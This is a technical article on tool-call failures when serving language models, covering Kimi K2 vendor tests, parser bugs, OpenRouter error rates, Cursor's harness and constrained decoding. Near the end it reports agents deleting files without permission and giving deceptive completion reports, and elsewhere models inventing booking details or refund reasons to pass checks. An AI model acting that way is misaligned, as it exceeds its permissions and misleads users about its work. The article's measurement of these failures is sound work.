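Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2's weights, so any company can sell access to the model. After users complained about unreliable tool calls, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which replays 4,000 requests against each company's service and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the 2,000 public requests are conversations with a tool declaration attached, averaging about 4,300 characters. In one, a user chats about phone wallpapers with a web search and a page reader available, and Moonshot's service answers in text.

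These requests are a fixed test set, not a sample of real traffic, so a service where 28% of tool-calling responses fail validation in this test may have a much lower or higher failure rate with its own customers.

The verifier first checks whether the calls are valid:

schema accuracy = tool-calling responses that pass validation / all tool-calling responses

Neither tool in EvalScope's example forbids extra fields, so an invented field like those Ronacher saw in Claude's edits would pass. These are the results from 15 November 2025 for two versions of the model:

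| Service | Kimi K2-0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Infinigence | 100% | 99.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Groq | 100% | – |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | – |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Volc | 72.9% | – |
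| Baseten | 72.5% | – |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| GMICloud | – | 96.0% |
| Parasail | – | 87.1% |
| Google Vertex | – | 85.8% |

SGLang, like vLLM, is an open-source program for running models. Every figure except Nebius's is based on more than 1,000 tool-calling responses, so chance can't explain a gap of 28 points.

A service that handles one version well may not do so with the next. DeepInfra fell from 100% to 86.9%, while AtlasCloud rose from 72.4% to 95.7%. A service has to set up the template and parser for each model, which may be why the rankings change so much.

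Some hosts may also run the model with rounded weights (quantization), which changes the model itself. But six services scored between 72% and 76% on K2-0905, and six separate choices about rounding would probably not have such similar effects. A shared cause, such as the absence of constrained decoding, seems more likely. OpenRouter also thinks, based on live traffic, that parsers matter more than quantization. Moonshot advises hosts to use the corrected model files, rename the identifiers of earlier tool calls and add constrained decoding.

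### Agreement on when to call

Schema accuracy leaves out every response that contains no recognised call. If a parser misses a call and returns it as text, the call disappears from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The verifier therefore also measures how often a service calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Precision is the share of the host's tool-calling responses where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling responses that the host matched. The F1 score combines them:

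F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even Moonshot's own service doesn't reach 100% when it repeats the test, because the model samples its tokens at random. The service averaged 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot accepts scores above 80% and 73% respectively, and most hosts passed.

Groq had perfect schema accuracy for K2-0905 but an F1 score of 69.5%. It returned 1,042 tool-calling responses, compared with 1,274 from Moonshot's service. The F1 score implies that about 805 of these were for the same requests. Groq therefore missed about 469 of the requests where Moonshot's service called a tool, and called a tool on about 237 where Moonshot's service didn't. A repeat run by Moonshot's service would miss only about 200 requests.

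One possible reason appears in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on Groq's developer forum. Groq's staff write there that they changed the parser to detect more failed tool calls and return an error so the developer can retry. If this parser was running during the test, it could have removed bad calls before the verifier counted them. Groq's 100% would then show only that the calls its service delivered were valid, since the model may have written invalid ones that the parser rejected.

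Chutes had the opposite problem with K2 Thinking. It answered 3,657 of the 4,000 requests with tool calls, almost twice as many as Moonshot's service, and its F1 score was 68.1%. By the same calculation, about 1,750 of those requests were ones that Moonshot's service answered without a tool. The verifier doesn't measure which service was right, but a shop whose assistant started calling tools twice as often would probably see many more out-of-scope calls, and most of them would pass a schema check.

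### Three faults that hid most of the calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM and found out how a host can lose tool calls. In the first attempt, with K2-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0, only 248 responses contained a recognised call, and 218 of those were valid. In the comparison run, Moonshot's service had returned 1,286 tool-calling responses, all valid.

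Most of the losses came from a missing generation prompt, the few tokens that a chat template normally adds to the end of the model's input to open the assistant's turn. The software has to request these tokens with an option called `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's template function named explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM silently dropped the option, so the input stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering it.

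The engineer found this by building the input outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then named the option explicitly in Kimi's files, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM so it would pass on such standard options for other models too.

Another fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When a model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, its message has empty text. vLLM converted this empty text into a list with one empty item, but Kimi's template expected plain text. It therefore inserted the list's programming notation into the conversation, so the model read this just before its own earlier call:

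```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

vLLM's parser was also too strict. Kimi gives each call an identifier made of the word `functions`, the tool's name and a number, as in `functions.search:2`. If the history contains identifiers from another system, such as `search:0`, the model may copy their style and write `search:2`. The parser split the identifier at the full stop to find the tool's name. When there was no full stop, it failed and discarded the whole call, even though the name and arguments were readable. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all earlier identifiers before the model sees them. vLLM warns of a similar problem with one template for Mistral's models, which stops with an error unless each identifier has exactly nine digits. vLLM's own identifiers are much longer.

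After the fixes, the model returned 1,325 tool-calling responses, 1,007 of them valid. The F1 score was 83.6%, close to what Moonshot's service scores on a repeat of the test, so vLLM now called tools on the right requests about as reliably as Moonshot did.

After the repairs, schema accuracy fell from 88% (218 of 248 calls) to 76% (1,007 of 1,325). The broken version had lost about four fifths of the calls, and the remaining ones were more often valid. A host that looked only at schema accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repairs made things worse.

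### Moonshot's Enforcer

The repaired version still produced 318 invalid responses. In some of them, the model called a tool, such as the image generator `img_gen`, that appeared in the conversation history but not in the current declaration. Dograh's voice agents made the same mistake. The published results don't separate these undeclared calls from other invalid ones, so the 24% failure rate can't be compared with the rates of undeclared calls on BFCL or *MCP-Bench*.

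Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi at the time. The 100% scores for Moonshot's service therefore measure K2 with the Enforcer and don't show that K2 follows every schema without it.

Newer results support this. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran Moonshot's tool-calling test on Kimi K2.6. Blanco (2026) reports in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling* that schema accuracy was 92% on vLLM 0.28 without constraints and 100% on vLLM 0.31 with them. Ubicloud had previously maintained its own modified version of vLLM to reach 100% (*Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*). The constraints are off by default because, according to Blanco, they break other models, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1.

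On vLLM without constraints, 24% of K2-0905's responses were invalid, compared with 13% for K2 Thinking and 8% for K2.6. Moonshot may have trained the later models to follow schemas better. But vLLM also improved between the 2025 and 2026 tests, and the set of requests may have changed, so the models alone may not explain the drop.

Ubicloud's test was part of the original verifier's successor, which Moonshot released with K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that a large share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the new version first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then runs the tool-calling test, two image benchmarks, a mathematics benchmark and a coding test. The mathematics benchmark needs very long answers, which expose faults in memory handling and quantization that short tests miss. Moonshot's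 own service scores 98.4% on the mathematics benchmark, which gives hosts a reference score. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard.

### Parser faults that look like the model's mistakes

A developer who receives a bad call usually can't tell whether the model wrote it that way. According to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, failures by the model and failures by the parser look identical in the response. NVIDIA recommends repeating the request with an option that returns every token the model generated. The developer can then join the tokens to reconstruct the original text and compare it with the call the parser produced.

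The most obvious parser fault is a tool call that arrives as ordinary text. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, describes voice agents that read their tool calls aloud to customers because the host had no parser for the model's format. Wilson works for LiveKit, which sells hosting with the parsers set up, so the company gains if developers blame other hosts. But developers can easily run his proposed test on any service by sending one request that clearly needs a tool and checking whether the call appears in the response's tool-call field or in its text.

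Reasoning models need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the answer. If the host misconfigures it, a correct call can stay hidden in the reasoning. Red Hat warns that the parser can also take arguments from the reasoning text instead of the call. If the reasoning mentions a €20 refund but the call correctly specifies €18.50, the parser could then pass on €20. Red Hat also describes parsers that keep only the first of several calls, and parsers that pass on empty values when a call uses the label `parameters` instead of `arguments`.

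Blanco reports that an internal agent's accuracy dropped to 70% when a developer moved it from a commercial service to Qwen2.5-7B on vLLM. The developer attributed the drop to using the wrong parser. Correcting the server's settings raised accuracy above 97% without changing the model.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check, but it may also damage tool calls. *Truncated JSON / Unterminated String in Tool Calling with kimi-k2.6*, a bug report by bencswong2 on Hugging Face, describes frequent broken JSON when K2.6 ran with speculative decoding on vLLM. K2.5 worked correctly with its own draft model on the same software and hardware. This is one user's report, and the fault could lie in K2.6, its draft model or the way vLLM combines them.

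### NVIDIA's probes

NVIDIA has tried to assign each failure to a cause. Dynamo is its open-source software for running models across many machines, with vLLM or SGLang underneath. On 5 June 2026, its developers sent 36 to 48 test requests to each of seven models, covering version 1.2.0 and the development version that would follow it. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) counts parser errors, broken interface rules and timeouts as Dynamo's failures. The rest are failures of the model or the engine underneath, or need further inspection:

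| Model | Version 1.2.0: Dynamo | Version 1.2.0: other | Development version: Dynamo | Development version: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 21 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 2 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 46 | 2 of 46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 2 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
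| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

Dynamo caused 32 of the 51 failures in version 1.2.0 and 9 of the 25 in the development version. Kimi K2.6 accounts for most of the improvement. Of its 21 Dynamo failures in version 1.2.0, three were timeouts, and in the other 18 the parser left tool calls in the reasoning or put the final answer in the wrong field. Testing K2.6 only on version 1.2.0 would have given a failure rate of 61% (22 of 36), compared with 6% on the development version.

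For gpt-oss-120b, the same comparison suggests that the problem comes from the model or the engine. The model still had 12 other failures after the update, mostly because it made one call when the request needed several, or answered a calculation in text instead of calling a tool.

These percentages aren't rates for ordinary use, because NVIDIA ran the same scenarios with and without streaming, so one fault often counts twice, and because some requests deliberately target the parser. One such request has the model write a database query containing text that looks like the markers around a tool call. Gemma's call arrived with the query cut off before that text. The shortened query was still a string, so a parser fault like this can make a correct call wrong without causing it to fail a schema check.

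The split between causes is also uncertain. Four of MiniMax's six other failures disappeared in the development version, though the model was the same. Random variation could explain this, or the serving software may have contributed to failures that NVIDIA hadn't attributed to it.

Parser faults also return as the software changes. NVIDIA's July release notes, *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026), stated that the version fixed every known tool-calling defect for the models Dynamo already supported. NVIDIA's later troubleshooting guide lists two open defects. If a model quotes the marker that opens a tool call, the newer parser can cut off the rest of the answer. If the marker that ends the reasoning arrives in two pieces, the tool call that follows can stay in the reasoning.

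Kimi K3's developers have replaced the text template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the replacement, a program that builds the model's input directly as tokens and treats anything from users or tools as ordinary content, so text that resembles a marker can't act as one. vLLM also constrains K3's tool calls as the model writes them.

### How much of the failure rate belongs to the model

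Measuring a model's own failure rate requires a correct prompt, the recommended sampling settings, unconstrained decoding, and the raw output before parsing. None of the published figures for K2-0905 fully meets these conditions. The 0% on Moonshot's service was measured with the Enforcer on. The 12% on the first vLLM run covers only the few calls recorded despite a broken prompt. The 24% after the repairs is the closest to the model's own rate on this test because the prompt was correct and decoding was unconstrained, but the parser may have caused some of those failures.

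Even with the same prompt and parser, the engine can change what the model writes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Pape and colleagues that ran one reasoning model on five engines with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, varied by 16.6 points. Some of the difference came from default settings that a host can correct, and some from small numerical differences that build up as engines trade exactness for speed. Mathematics scores can't be converted into tool-calling failure rates, but a difference in a single early token can determine whether a model calls a tool.

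Outsiders can't separate a closed model from its serving software. Akash and Gupta found zero undeclared calls in 2,599 for Claude as Anthropic serves it, which includes any template, parser or check that Anthropic applies. That is still the figure a developer needs, as long as the service doesn't change.

Developers using open models can choose the host, and should treat each combination of model, host and software version as a separate product. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1, and found that hosts differed in speed, maximum input length, which companies' interface formats they supported and how they reported errors. Before a shop moves its refund assistant to a cheaper host, it should rerun its test requests there and count both missing and invalid tool calls.

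## Error rates in live traffic

In live use, the share of tool-calling responses that break their declared schema ranges from 0.5% or less to about 8%, depending on the model and its host. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, which forwards developers' requests to the companies that host models. Cursor, a code editor, and Arena, an evaluation company, have also published figures, but Cursor's combine model mistakes with harness faults, and Arena's mostly show how models compare with each other.

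### How OpenRouter counts a failed request

According to Clark's *Provider Variance* (2025), OpenRouter began checking the tool calls in its traffic in August 2025 and had checked billions by October. These calls come from working applications and use whatever schemas the developers wrote, unlike the test requests that Moonshot replays against its hosts.

For each call in a response, OpenRouter checks that the arguments are readable JSON, that the request declared a tool of that name, and that the arguments fit the tool's schema. A call with no name also fails. In the refund example, a refund of 1850 would pass all these checks, as would a refund that nobody asked for.

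The published rate counts requests rather than calls:

tool call error rate = requests with at least one failed call / requests where the model finished by calling tools

If the model repairs a bad call in its next response, the two responses count as one failed request out of two.

Several details of the method raise or lower the rate:

| Situation | How OpenRouter treats it | Effect on the rate |
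|---|---|---|
| The tool has no schema, or one that doesn't compile | Any arguments count as valid | Lowers it |
| The schema compiles but makes the validator crash | The call counts as neither valid nor failed | Lowers it if the call was bad |
| The token limit cuts off the last call | Not an error | Lowers it |
| The schema uses rules newer than Draft 7, an older version of JSON Schema | The validator ignores those rules | Lowers it |
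| The schema sets a text pattern | JavaScript's pattern rules apply, which differ slightly from the standard's | Could go either way |
| The parser leaves a call in the text | OpenRouter records it but doesn't count it as an invalid call | Lowers it |
| One of several calls in a response is bad | The whole request fails | Raises it compared with a per-call rate |
| The model answers only in text | The request isn't in the denominator | Raises it compared with a rate for all requests |

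Most of these choices favour the host. Some are easy to defend, since a host shouldn't be blamed for a developer's broken schema or low token limit. The way OpenRouter treats lost calls is more of a problem. It detects a call left in the text only if the text begins with the name of a declared tool, and even then it excludes the call from the error rate. A host whose parser lost most of its calls, as in the first vLLM test of Kimi K2, could therefore still show a low error rate. Clark notes that when OpenRouter picked hosts by hand in October 2025, it also required them to call tools about as often as other hosts of the same model.

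The rate also depends on how strict the developers' schemas are, and it includes any bad calls that users deliberately provoked.

### From 8% to 1% by changing hosts

OpenRouter's *Tool Calling Accuracy* (2025) ranked GPT-5 first for accuracy that August, with Claude Opus 4.1 close behind at 99.5%, or one tool-calling request in 200 with a bad call. Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the most popular model for tool calling, handled over 5 million of these requests in a week. At that volume, a 0.5% failure rate would mean over 25,000 failed requests. OpenRouter also described invented tools as a common problem for open models and a negligible one for most proprietary models, which fits the benchmark results for Claude and Qwen3.

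In March 2026, OpenRouter changed how it chooses a host for requests that include tools. The previous method gave most weight to price. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, explains that the new one re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes. It compares each host's speed, tool call errors and benchmark scores with those of other hosts of the same model, and moves any that do unusually badly to the back of the queue. These were the first results:

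| Model | Error rate before | Error rate after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | About 8% | About 1% | 88% |
| GLM-4.7 | About 8% | About 1% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6% | 3.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not given | Not given | 16% |

The new method changes only which hosts receive requests. If users kept sending similar requests, most of the GLM models' 8% error rate must have come from particular hosts. The remaining 1% may not be the models' own error rate, since some hosts may block or discard bad calls, as with Kimi K2. gpt-oss-120b improved much less, so either its hosts share the same faults or more of its errors come from the model.

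Oliva compares the rates before and after the change, but the period after it lasted only about two days. A large customer who arrived or left during that time could have shifted the rates. That might explain DeepSeek's 16%, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 8% to 1%. A stronger test would have sent a random half of the requests through the old method while the rest went through the new one.

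Changes in the error rate also didn't match changes in task success. DeepSeek's error rate fell the least of the four, but its score on the airline tasks of τ²-bench rose from 69% to 74%. gpt-oss-120b's error rate fell by more than a third, but its score rose only from 53% to 55%. Many failures on these tasks involve calls that a schema check accepts. In an example from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a customer asks Llama 3.1 8B to remove a passenger from a booking. The model begins by inventing a reservation ID and a passenger called John Doe. Both fit the schema, so the call would have counted as valid in live traffic.

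More recent figures cover all the models that the new routing applies to. In late October 2026, OpenRouter gave their error rate as 3.9% before the new routing and 1.7% after it. By 3 December, the figures on OpenRouter's benchmark page were 4.1% and 1.1%. The "before" figure changed too, so it can't be a fixed baseline from March, and the models or the period it covers have probably changed.

Error rates can differ widely between models and between hosts, even when the average is 1.1%. The Performance tab of every model's page on OpenRouter shows a daily error rate for each host, which is a better guide than the average for a developer choosing a model or host. OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Tool Calling and Function Calling* ranks models by how much people use them, so it doesn't help compare error rates.

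### Comparing live rates

A host can have a high error rate because it runs the model badly or because its customers have difficult schemas. Oliva gives the example of one host that mostly serves users of the coding agent Kilo Code and another that mostly serves demonstration apps. Suppose two hosts run a model equally well, and both fail on 10% of complex coding requests and 1% of simple ones. If coding makes up 80% of the first host's traffic and 20% of the second's, their error rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%.

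According to Clark, OpenRouter deals with this by reducing the share of large customers in its sample, comparing hosts on requests from the same app, and checking that the schemas are about equally complex. The daily rates on the Performance tab are simple ratios of request counts, so a gap like the one above could appear there. The same problem affects comparisons between models. If developers choose one model for long coding tasks and another for weather lookups, the first may have the higher error rate even if it is better at calling tools.

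Oliva reports that hosts differ most just after a model comes out, when the serving software still needs patches for its template and call format. Kimi K2's developers had changes to vLLM and SGLang ready on the first day, but getting everything right still took weeks. An error rate measured in a model's first week may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate a month later.

OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in these figures. It can use a large drop in errors to promote its routing, which, according to Oliva, may favour hosts that charge more than the cheapest one. The hosts are also its business partners, and in October 2025 it held back the full dataset to give them time to respond. Outsiders can't check the figures because the logs are private, but OpenRouter describes its checks in detail and names the validator, so developers can apply the same method to their own logs.

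### Cursor's tool errors

Cursor has a built-in coding agent that can use models from several companies. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how its developers track failed tool calls. They treat every unknown error as a bug in the harness. Other errors are expected, such as when a model proposes an incorrect edit or tries to read a file that doesn't exist, and the developers sort these by cause:

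| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `InvalidArguments`, `UnexpectedEnvironment` | Mistakes by the model and contradictions in its context |
| `ProviderError` | Outages at outside services, such as web search or image generation |
| `UserAborted` | Calls that the user stopped |
| `Timeout` | Calls that took too long |

The developers receive an alert when any tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed threshold. They also receive one when expected errors rise well above a baseline, which they calculate for each tool and each model because models make mistakes at different rates. The cause of an error can be unclear. When a file search times out, the search tool may be slow, or the model may have written an inefficient query for a very large codebase.

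Heule and Katz report that a focused effort brought all tool calls to "at least 2 or often 3 9s of reliability", meaning that at least 99%, and often 99.9%, of calls succeed. Unexpected errors fell by an order of magnitude. A session of 16 independent calls would have a 15% chance of at least one failure at 99% reliability and a 1.6% chance at 99.9%.

These figures aren't rates of schema violations. Cursor counts a search that times out as a failure, but OpenRouter would count the same call as valid if it fitted the schema. Heule and Katz also don't say whether their reliability figures include expected errors, such as reading a missing file. The tenfold fall seems to concern the errors that Cursor treats as its own bugs, so it is evidence that the harness improved, not that models follow schemas more closely.

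Even so, some of Cursor's harness changes target the model's mistakes. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to use string replacement. Both can use either format, but according to Heule and Katz, using an unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning tokens and leads to more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on, much as Willison suggested for independent harnesses.

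Cursor made another change for users who switch models mid-conversation. The new model inherits a history full of calls to the previous model's tools. Dograh's voice agents and Kimi K2 called tools they no longer had in the same situation. Cursor adds instructions telling the new model that it is taking over from another one and should avoid tools that appear in the history but not in its own set. A user can also give the work to a subagent, which starts with an empty history. Heule and Katz don't report how often models called tools they didn't have before or after the change.

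They do find that a failed call can harm a session even when the model corrects it. The error stays in the context, where it uses tokens and makes the model's later decisions worse. This would be one reason for errors to cluster in live sessions.

In November 2025, Aigazine reported that the analytics company PostHog had tool error rates of roughly 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, around 2% for GPT-5.1, slightly more for Gemini 3 Pro and nearly 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are close to OpenRouter's rates, but the similarity may mean little. Without PostHog's definition of an error, it is impossible to tell how many errors came from bad calls and how many came from tools that failed on good calls.

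### Undeclared and out-of-scope calls

OpenRouter labels calls to undeclared tools `UnknownName`, but its published error rate combines them with the other kinds of error. The combined rate is an upper limit on undeclared calls, so in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 called an undeclared tool in at most 0.5% of its tool-calling requests, among the calls that OpenRouter received.

Benchmarks can't establish what share of live errors each type accounts for. If gpt-oss-120b called undeclared tools as often in live traffic as on *MCP-Bench* (2.3% of calls), and each request had one call, these calls would account for about two thirds of the model's 3.5% error rate. But the benchmark's tool lists are probably longer than those of many live applications, so the live rate may differ.

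Arena measures undeclared calls in live use more directly. People use its website to give agents real work, such as writing code or researching a topic. In one week, the agents made about 2 million tool calls across 160,480 tasks. Arena marks a task as a "tool hallucination" failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. This includes calls with invented names and calls where broken syntax or stray reasoning text ends up in the tool name field.

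Arena assigns models to sessions at random. No model systematically gets the harder users or tasks, which avoids the main problem with comparing OpenRouter's rates. But the leaderboard reports relative scores:

score = average result with this model − average result across all models

The score compares the share of tasks spoiled by a model's undeclared calls with the average across models, so a developer can use it to choose between models but not to work out how often the chosen one will call a missing tool. If undeclared calls spoiled 2% of tasks with one model and 4% on average, that model would score two points better than average. It would get the same score if it never made an undeclared call and the average was 2%.

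The measure also counts failures per task rather than per call. With about 13 calls per task, a model that named an undeclared tool in 0.1% of its calls would fail about 1.3% of tasks, if errors were independent across calls. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers 69 models and over a million sessions, does not use this measure. It combines task completion, praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with command-line tools.

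The closest live measure of out-of-scope calls is Arena's Alignment Index, released in October 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, one of its three signals is unauthorized actions, and the other two, false attribution and deceptive completion, concern what the agent tells the user. Arena compared 27 models on 90,000 real sessions and found that newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission.

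OpenRouter, Cursor and Arena publish rates and scores for live use, but none of these shows what share of all calls is undeclared. OpenRouter could calculate that share from the labels it already records, but it couldn't calculate the share of out-of-scope calls because its checks don't detect them.

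## What validation, retries and constrained decoding fix

A harness that checks each call against the current declaration can stop every undeclared call, malformed call and schema mismatch from running. Constrained decoding keeps the model from writing most of them in the first place. Neither does much about calls that are valid but wrong. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced a valid restaurant order every time with constrained decoding, but almost one in five orders was wrong.

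### Validation and retries

The harness validates a call after parsing it and before running the tool. If the name lookup or the schema check fails, the harness can return an error and let the model try again, as Akash and Gupta's harness did with its "tool not found" reply.

Suppose a share p of calls has a fault, the check detects a share d of those faults, and each retry after a detected fault has a chance r of failing the check again. After k retries, two kinds of faulty call remain:

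executed with a fault = p × (1 − d)

blocked and never repaired = p × d × r^k

If 2% of calls have a fault, the check detects half of them, and 10% of retries fail, the rates are:

| Retries allowed | Executed with a fault | Blocked and never repaired | Chance of at least one of either in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 87% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 64% |

A second retry fixes almost nothing, because faults that the check can't detect never trigger a retry. After the first retry, improving the check helps more than trying again.

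The formula also assumes that a call that passes on a retry is correct. A model that left out the reason for a refund might make up "late" to pass validation, and the harness would then execute a faulty call after blocking the first one.

Retries can also fail more often than first attempts. In the session where Claude Opus 4.8 added invented keys to 20% of its edits, two retries would leave 0.8% of edits unfinished if each retry also failed 20% of the time. If the conversation that caused the first failure also made half of the retries fail, two retries would leave 5% of edits unfinished.

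Each retry costs tokens as well. The model has to read the whole conversation again, now with the failed call and the error message in it, and every later response rereads both. For a conversation of C tokens, a call of c, an error message of e and m later responses, one retry adds:

C + 2c + e + m(c + e)

With a 20,000-token conversation, a 400-token call, a 100-token error and 15 later responses, one retry adds 28,400 tokens. If 1% of calls need a retry, that averages 284 tokens per call, and if 20% do, it averages 5,680. The bill usually rises by less than the full price of these tokens, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

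The effect of failed attempts on the context may matter more, since Heule and Katz found that errors left in a conversation make the model's later decisions worse. A harness could delete the failed attempt once a retry succeeds, but that also removes the error message, so the model may repeat the mistake.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. With constrained decoding, the serving software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the ones that remain. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, simplified here, the new probability of a token s is:

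P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the schema allows s, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens, so dividing by it makes the new ones add up to 1.

Take Pi's original edit tool at the point where Ronacher found the invented keys. The model has written both declared fields and has just closed the `newText` string. With made-up probabilities, and ignoring spaces and line breaks, the step looks like this:

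| Next token | Original probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 78% | Yes | 100% |
| `,` | 20% | No | 0% |
| `]` | 2% | No | 0% |

The schema has no keys left for a comma to introduce, so the software blocks the comma. The allowed tokens have a total probability Z of 0.78, all of it on the closing brace, so dividing by Z raises the brace's probability to 0.78 / 0.78 = 1. The model closes the replacement, and the edit is correct.

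The result is less tidy if the schema has an optional field. Suppose the shop's refund tool also accepts an optional `note`, and the model has the same probabilities after writing the reason. The comma is now allowed, because it could introduce a note. Z is 0.98, and the comma's probability rises slightly to 20.4%. But suppose that after a comma the model would write the undeclared key `notify` 90% of the time, `note` 5% of the time and other undeclared keys 5% of the time. The software blocks everything except `note`, so the model has to write a note that it probably never intended:

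| Outcome | Unconstrained | Constrained | Unconstrained, retried until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund without a note | 78% | 79.6% | 98.7% |
| Valid refund with a note | 1% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| Invalid call | 21% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, constrained decoding makes the correct call slightly more likely, but it turns most of the invalid calls into valid ones with an unwanted note. Rejecting invalid calls and retrying works much better, as long as each retry has the same probabilities as the first attempt. Constrained decoding does worse because it checks only whether a comma could lead to a valid call, not how likely the model was to follow the comma with a valid key.

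OpenAI's strict mode partly avoids this problem. It requires every field to be present, so a developer makes a value optional by letting the field accept `null`. The model must then include `note`, but it can set the value to `null`.

### What strict mode guarantees

Constrained decoding became a standard feature of commercial models in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that gpt-4-0613 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time in tests. A new version of GPT-4o reached 93% through training and 100% when constrained decoding was added. These models are long out of date, but the 7% failure rate mattered because, if failures were independent, about half of all ten-call tasks would contain at least one.

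To apply the constraint, OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. After each token, the software uses the grammar to find which tokens may come next. Preparing a typical new schema took under 10 seconds in 2024, and a complex one up to a minute. OpenAI then stored the result, so later requests with the same schema avoided this delay.

OpenAI now recommends strict mode for every function. With it on, Anthropic guarantees both a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. But each company supports only part of JSON Schema, and the parts differ. These limits come from OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*:

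| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | Must be present but may be `null` | Up to 24 per request |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Not supported |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Not supported |
| Minimum length of a list | Any | Only 0 or 1 |
| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 20 strict tools, 16 parameters that accept several types |

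With OpenAI's models, a shop could therefore put a €15 refund limit in the schema, though not with fine-tuned versions. With Claude, the same schema produces an error in strict mode. Anthropic's libraries can move the limit into the field's description, but there it is only a hint to the model, so the shop has to enforce the limit in its own code.

Anthropic limits schema complexity because each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. A schema within all the published limits can still fail if its grammar is too large or takes more than 180 seconds to prepare.

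The guarantee also has exceptions. With both companies, a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. If a fine-tuned OpenAI model makes several calls in one response, strict mode is off for those calls. When OpenAI's Responses interface falls back to best-effort calling, it marks the tool `strict: false` in its response, which a harness can check.

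Claude may also change the capitalization of an enum value, such as writing "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema lists "Conversation topic 3". Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing these values. A harness that uses strict mode still needs a validator for all these cases.

### How many real schemas the engines cover

The programs that apply constraints, called grammar engines, also differ in how much of JSON Schema they handle. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested four open engines along with OpenAI's and Google's services. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how often the output satisfied the schema. These are the results for 1,707 function-calling schemas and for 1,240 hard ones, which have between 100 and 500 fields:

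| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | – |

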